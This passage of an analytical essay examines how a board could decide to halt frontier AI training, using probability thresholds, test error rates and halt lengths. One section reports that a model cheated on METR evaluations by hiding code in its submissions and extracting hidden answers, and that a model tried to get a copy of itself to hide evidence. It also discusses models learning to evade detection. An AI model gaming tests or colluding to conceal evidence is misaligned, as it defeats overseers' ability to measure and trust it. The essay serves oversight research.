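In the averaging example, the 10 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 accounts for 99 percent of the expected loss from a missed crossing. If the chance of that loss were 1 percent, the break-even probability would be 8 percent, and if it were 0.1 percent, 33 percent. The threshold thus depends mostly on the probability of the worst case, which is usually the estimate with the least evidence.

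Counting future generations makes the problem worse. In the extinction scenario, the break-even probability is 1.2 percent when the loss includes only Americans alive today. If including people who might live in the future made the loss a million times larger, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 85 million. No test could show that a crossing was less likely than that, so the board would have to stop almost any training run that someone found worrying.

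In Jones's models, giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable extinction risk falls to zero as people stop discounting the future, even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds in one case that society should accept a risk of about 91 percent, because longer lives benefit all future generations. In that case the population also grows faster forever. In a simpler example without the faster population growth, where AI doubles life expectancy, the tolerable risk is 50 percent.

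An unlimited benefit can distort the answer just as an unlimited loss can. With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls "unappealing". If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, or 2.6 percent with a coefficient of 3. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. They also find that it may be best not to build such AI at all if the danger can't be removed completely. Unlimited well-being can overturn that second conclusion, but they find that society should still spend a great deal to reduce the risk.

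A small probability alone is not a reason to ignore a danger. Few airline passengers would want regulators to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Engineers can support such a figure with data on components and past flights. Nobody has comparable data on extinction from AI, so a one-in-a-million estimate could easily be off by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

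Speculative disasters can also count against a halt. Halting might lead to a permanent surveillance state or prevent a cure for some later plague. If the board counts a one in a million chance of disaster from continuing, it has to count equally speculative disasters from halting, and it may have no idea which are more likely. The board could debate such possibilities indefinitely without finding a reason to prefer either choice.

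The board could include an extreme loss only if someone can describe how the model would cause it and what evidence would raise or lower its probability. The extinction scenario might pass that test, since evaluators can check whether a model can escape its controls or help design a pathogen, but a bare claim that anything is possible would not. This rule could exclude a real danger that nobody has yet understood, so the board should calculate the threshold with and without the extreme case. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent with the extreme case and 20 percent without it. If the probability of a crossing is 30 percent, the board should halt either way. If it is 5 percent, the decision depends on whether the board includes the extreme case, and the members should say openly how likely they think that case is.

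## What test results can show and when to wait for more

A board that has settled on a threshold, whether 1 percent or 20, still needs an estimate of the probability of a crossing to compare with it. Evaluators start from a prior and revise it after each test. How far they should revise it depends on how often the test misses a crossing and how often it raises a false alarm.

### How one result changes the probability

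Suppose the prior probability that a model has crossed is 5 percent, and a test detects 80 percent of crossings but also flags 10 percent of models that have not crossed. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have crossed, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that have not crossed. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a crossing from 5 percent to about 30 percent (40 of 135). Of the 865 models that the test does not flag, 10 have crossed, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 1.2 percent.

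An alarm is eight times as likely if there has been a crossing as if there hasn't (0.8/0.1), and a clear result is 0.22 times as likely (0.2/0.9). Each further independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds of a crossing by 8 if it raises an alarm, or by 0.22 if it is clear.

| Results so far | Probability of a crossing | R = 1 (halt above 50%) | R = 9 (halt above 10%) | R = 99 (halt above 1%) |
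|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three alarms | 96% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Two alarms | 77% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| One alarm | 30% | Continue | Halt | Halt |
| One alarm, one clear | 8.6% | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| No test | 5% | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| One clear | 1.2% | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| Two clear | 0.26% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

At R = 1, one alarm doesn't justify a halt, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1 and most alarms are false. At R = 99, passing one test isn't enough to justify continuing, so the board can be right to stop the run even if the developer truthfully reports that its model passed.

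The R = 99 decision is very close, and six months of work depends on it. If the test detected 83 percent of crossings instead of 80, a single clear result would bring the probability just under 1 percent and training could continue.

### Repeated runs that share a flaw

Evaluators can easily repeat a test, but multiplying the odds after each run is correct only if the errors are independent. If some of the questions leaked into a harmless model's training data, the model will answer them correctly and trigger the alarm on every run, so ten alarms are no better evidence than one.

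If leaks account for only half of the false alarms, 5 percent of harmless models set off the alarm on every run, while at most 80 percent of models that have crossed do. An unbroken series of alarms is therefore at most 16 times as likely with a crossing as without one, and with a 5 percent prior the probability of a crossing can't rise above 46 percent. Evaluators who wrongly treated the runs as independent would report 77 percent after two alarms and 96 percent after three. A board with a 50 percent standard would halt on those figures, although no number of reruns could raise the correct probability to 50 percent.

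Passing many tests is also weak evidence that a model is harmless, because a model that looks harmless on every available test will pass a hundred of them whether or not it is harmless. To learn more, the evaluators have to change whatever might be wrong with the test, for instance by using new questions or independent graders. Even an independent second team adds little if it reuses the first team's questions. A trial in which novices attempt the task with the model's help avoids memorized questions and generous grading, though it has other problems.

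### What is known about error rates

The 80 and 10 percent in the example are invented. A limited search found no published measurements of how often dangerous-capability tests miss crossings or raise false alarms. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of such testing and considers applying it to real evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Apollo Research. It concludes that detection rates are hard to infer from what evaluators report.

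To measure a detection rate directly, evaluators would need models known to have crossed, and even ten wouldn't be enough. If a test flagged eight of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. With a 5 percent prior, a clear result would then leave the probability of a crossing between 0.15 and 3 percent, so a board with a 1 percent threshold wouldn't know whether the probability was above or below it.

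Laboratories could practice on substitutes. For instance, they could train models in a harmless skill, teach them to conceal it, and count how often evaluators find it. This would give a much larger sample and would at least show how well evaluators uncover deliberately hidden skills, although a dangerous skill that nobody planned may be easier or harder to find.

A single detection rate is a simplification in any case, because a model far past the threshold is easier to catch than one that has barely crossed it. In the model that Bova and colleagues built, danger runs on a scale from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. The chance that the tests have missed a crossing is

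e^(−k × d)

where d is how far the model is past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k = 0.5, the tests miss 61 percent of models that are one level past the threshold and 8 percent of those five levels past it. With k = 2, they miss 14 percent at one level and almost none at five. If evaluators run short of money and k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing even a level-10 model rises to 41 percent for the weaker tests and 9 percent for the stronger ones.

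Tests are therefore weakest just after a crossing, when a halt could prevent the most harm. A model barely past the threshold is presumably less dangerous than one far beyond it, so some early misses do less damage. Bova and colleagues also left false alarms out of the formula to keep the mathematics manageable.

They warn that evaluators working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. A board could check such dismissals if the evaluators had measured the test's false-alarm rate. If the test is known to produce few false alarms, a team that dismisses nine alarms out of ten is probably explaining away real warnings.

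*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, and that the limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check. They did not agree on how to justify a specific threshold, and a few doubted that thresholds were the right tool.

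### One set of results on both sides of a threshold

Evaluators can also disagree about what a test's result is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

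Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
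|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a charter defined a crossing as a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. On the same set of runs, Sol would be well below the threshold by METR's usual method and well above it by the other two methods.

More runs of the same kind wouldn't settle which method is right, because an attempt that involves cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, and counting every one as a success probably overstates it. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR's usual method also makes a model look less capable the more it cheats.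 That is reasonable for measuring honest work, but a board worried about dangerous abilities would be wrongly reassured by a score that cheating had lowered.

A charter could fix the scoring method in advance, so that nobody could choose one after seeing the results. The board would then get a definite answer, but fixing the method would not make that answer reliable. A better charter would require all three figures and have the evaluators say how much weight each deserves. If they thought a crossing was 3, 65 and 98 percent likely under the three methods, and gave the methods weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the overall probability would be 31 percent. With that probability, the board should halt if R = 9 and continue if R = 1.

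Time horizon estimates are imprecise even when cheating is not an issue. METR earlier put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

METR did not call any of its three figures for Sol robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. It did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. An evaluator should use other evidence when a test turns out to be uninformative, but this means that METR's conclusions depended mostly on evidence from outside its test. The long-term trend is a poor guide to whether a model's capabilities have jumped suddenly, and the other scores came from OpenAI.

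METR also says that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. A halting board would need evaluators whose reports the developer cannot block, since otherwise the board might see mostly reassuring reports.

METR found Sol's misbehavior partly reassuring, because it was obvious enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If a deceptive model and a well-behaved one would both produce a clean record, the record has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind about whether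 the model is deceptive.

### When another test is worth the wait

A board that has just seen its first alarm often has a better option than a six-month halt or no halt. Suppose a six-month halt costs 26, at 1 a week, and would avert a harm of 130 if the model has crossed. The break-even probability of a crossing is then 20 percent. After one alarm the probability is about 30 percent, so continuing costs 38.5 on average, compared with 26 for halting. If the board has to decide at once, it should halt.

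Now suppose a second, independent test takes two weeks, and the board stops training in the meantime. If the test raises another alarm, the probability of a crossing rises to 77 percent and the board completes the six-month halt. If the result is clear, the probability falls to 8.6 percent and training resumes. Measured in weeks of halted training, the average loss is 2 for the wait, 7.4 for the rest of the halt after a second alarm, and 7.7 for crossings that the second test misses, for a total of 17.1. Waiting for the second test therefore saves the equivalent of almost nine weeks of halted training.

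The board could also let training continue while it waits. If a model that has crossed would do a tenth of its harm in those two weeks, continuing has a cost of 18.8, slightly more than pausing. Pausing has the lower cost if more than about 4.5 percent of the harm would occur in that time. The share could well be smaller for a model that is still isolated from the internet, but it might not be for one that already writes code for the laboratory's own systems.

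Another test has no value if no result could change the decision. After two alarms, a clear third result would still leave the probability at 43 percent, more than twice the threshold, so ordering one more test before acting would only lose time. But the board has to consider the whole series of tests it could run. At R = 99, with a 5 percent prior, two clear results can justify continuing even though one can't.

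Retesting also lets developers mislead the board. If a model has crossed, five independent attempts have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one clear result. If the board sees only that result, it will badly underestimate the danger. A charter should therefore require developers to report every run, including those they abandon, so that the board can weigh the results correctly.

### Detecting a crossing while training continues

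A model keeps improving during a training run, so even an accurate test result goes out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a general version of this problem in the early 1960s. Something changes at an unknown moment, and an observer receives a stream of noisy measurements whose pattern shifts after the change. The observer has to decide when to raise the alarm. Raising it early risks a false alarm, and raising it late lets the damage build up. In Shiryaev's formulation, known as *quickest detection*, the observer minimizes

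probability of a false alarm + c × average delay after the change

For a training run, the change is the crossing and the alarm is the halt. The constant c is the loss from one week's delay after a crossing, divided by the loss from a false halt.

Suppose each week of training carries a 1 percent chance of a crossing, and the evaluators run the earlier test every week. Each time, they raise their probability that a crossing has happened to allow for the new week of training, then update it for the test result. After a long series of clear results, the probability settles at about 0.3 percent. If testing stops while training continues, it climbs by about a percentage point a week and reaches nearly 10 percent after ten weeks, so a clear result needs an expiry date. If testing continues, one alarm raises the probability to 9 percent, a second in a row raises it to 48 percent, and a third raises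 it to 88 percent.

The table compares three simple rules, assuming that training would otherwise go on until the model crossed.

| The board halts after | Runs that end in a false halt | Average delay after a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 91% | 0.25 weeks |
| Two alarms in a row | 47% | 1.7 weeks |
| Three alarms in a row | 8% | 3.6 weeks |

Of these three rules, waiting for three alarms is best if a week's delay does less than about 0.16 times as much harm as a false halt. Waiting for two is best between 0.16 and 0.5 times, and halting at the first alarm is best above 0.5. If a week's delay does more than four times as much harm as a false halt, the board shouldn't let training begin, because even halting at the first alarm does more harm on average than never starting.

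Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to stop as soon as the posterior probability reaches a fixed level. Waiting for a fixed number of alarms in a row only approximates this, since earlier alarms are also evidence. The level stays fixed because the chance of a crossing is the same every week. If the developer planned to switch to a much more powerful training method in week ten, the right level would change as that week approached.

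This level can be higher than 1/(1 + R), which assumes that a board that doesn't halt now never will. A board that can halt next week risks only one more week of exposure by waiting. This is a good reason to wait if the harm builds up gradually, but not if a model could copy itself out of the laboratory in its first dangerous week, because c would then be enormous. To use Shiryaev's solution, evaluators must also know the test's error rates and how often crossings occur, and they currently know neither.

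### How the length of a halt changes the threshold

Suppose a false halt costs 1 a day and a missed crossing costs 1,000 more than a correct halt. A 14-day halt then breaks even when the probability of a crossing is 14/1,014, or 1.4 percent. The third column gives the break-even probabilities for longer halts. These figures hold only if a short halt prevents the same loss as a long one. The last two columns drop that assumption.

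| Length of halt | Cost if false | Threshold if each halt prevents the full loss | Loss prevented if short halts do less | Threshold in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 1.4% | 50 | 22% |
| 60 days | 60 | 5.7% | 250 | 19% |
| 90 days | 90 | 8.3% | 400 | 18% |
| 1,000 days | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 50% |

In the last column, a 14-day halt needs slightly stronger evidence than a 90-day one because it gives up less but achieves much less. A halt's short length is therefore not a sufficient reason for a low standard of proof.

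A short halt can prevent the full loss if it gives people time to do something decisive. In two weeks, engineers might close a security hole, or evaluators might finish a test that the board needs to decide whether to extend the halt. If nobody tests or repairs anything in that time, the halt will usually just postpone the harm by two weeks.

### Waiting periods that need no proof of a crossing

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period that doesn't depend on evidence of danger. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. The model can still do safety and alignment research, as Diario TI notes. Amodei wants a law that would set a similar waiting period, with an initial length of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

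Neither version requires anyone to prove a crossing. The wait starts because a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, which is much easier to establish than whether it is dangerous. Anthropic announced the same day that it was postponing its next training run by six weeks, and that was not a response to any incident either.

A low standard makes sense here because training can continue during a waiting period, so a day of waiting loses much less than a day of halting. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the wait took away all of that help, progress would slow to roughly half speed, so a 14-day wait would lose about a week of progress and a 90-day wait about six and a half weeks. The loss would be smaller than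 that because researchers would still have the older models. If a day of waiting loses a tenth as much as a day of halting, the break-even probability is 0.14 percent for 14 days and 0.9 percent for 90, provided that each wait prevents the full loss of 1,000.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait would prevent very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and he suspects that even six is too generous an estimate. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Over the same six generations, the periods Amodei proposes for the law would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to give up the project altogether, whatever its competitors do.

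Häggström's arithmetic is right if a wait only causes delay. A wait would be far more useful if evaluators used it to look for a crossing and the company kept the model out of research when they found one. Two independent tests of the quality assumed earlier would raise at least one alarm for 96 percent of models that had crossed. But Anthropic's commitment, as worded, ends after 14 days whatever the evaluators have found, although other company rules might still hold the model back. Extending the wait to 90 days would help most if it gave evaluators time to gather slower kinds of evidence, such as trials with novices, because running one flawed test six times as often would add little.

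The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Amodei argues that even a short period stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

### Requiring more proof as a halt lengthens

Amodei's proposals for legislation would require more justification for stronger measures. The wait would be automatic, but a model's training or release could be blocked only if the model exceeded a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. An agency would set those thresholds, and Diario TI notes that Amodei's essay gives no values for them. American law similarly lets police briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a prison sentence.

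A charter could adopt the thresholds in the third column of the halt-length table. With a 5 percent prior, the board could order a 14-day halt before any test. One alarm would raise the probability to 30 percent, enough for a 90-day halt but not a 1,000-day one. A second alarm would justify the 1,000-day halt. If the second result was clear, the probability would be 8.6 percent, barely enough for 90 days, and another clear result would lower it to 2 percent. The developer would face a 1,000-day halt only after the evaluators had time to find strong evidence.

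A board could end up imposing a long halt by repeatedly renewing a short one. If it considered each fortnight separately, it could renew a 14-day halt 71 times and stop training for almost three years on a probability of 2 percent. It would be wrongly crediting every renewal with preventing the full loss of 1,000, which can be prevented only once. The simplest safeguard is to make the standard of proof depend on the total number of days, including renewals.

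That safeguard can also end a halt too soon. If the probability stays at 20 percent throughout, a standard that depends on total days requires the halt to end after 250 days, because 250/1,250 is 20 percent. But if evaluators expect to finish a decisive test on day 260, resuming training on day 250 would be foolish. The board can't recover the 250 days, so it should weigh only the further delay against the harm it can still prevent. A charter could allow one extension when the evaluators name a specific test and the date they expect the result. Without that limit, the board could keep extending the halt because a decisive test always seemed close.

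The sliding scale also assumes that longer halts do more harm if they are unnecessary but don't prevent much more if they are needed. When preventing the harm takes years, a two-week halt can be harder to justify than a longer one, as in the last column of the table. A graduated rule is therefore most convincing when the early stages are for gathering evidence and the later stages are for acting on it.

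### Stating what would end a halt

Even a halt that requires strong evidence to start can drag on if nobody knows what would end it. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, makes this criticism of the global pause that Anthropic discussed in June 2026. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause needs a defined trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both, but it settled none of them. Hahn argues that a pause without such conditions is merely a deferral.

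Anthropic will extend its own training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. This condition sets a date, but Anthropic itself judges the progress, and outsiders can't tell what would satisfy the company.

A board with a probability threshold can be more exact. Suppose one alarm has raised the probability from 5 to 30 percent. At R = 9, one clear result from an independent test lowers it to 8.6 percent, and training can resume. A harmless model has a 90 percent chance of getting that result on the first attempt. At R = 99, the developer needs three clear results in a row. A model that has crossed has a 0.8 percent chance of producing them and a harmless model has a 73 percent chance, so most developers of harmless models could expect to resume training reasonably quickly.

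The charter also has to specify what happens if the tests aren't finished in time. If the halt then lapses, as the emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement do after thirty days, the burden of proof is on those who allege a crossing, whereas if it continues, the burden is on the developer. A lapse is the better default for a halt that began on weak evidence. But a developer could refuse the evaluators access to the model until the halt lapsed, so days without access shouldn't count toward the time limit.
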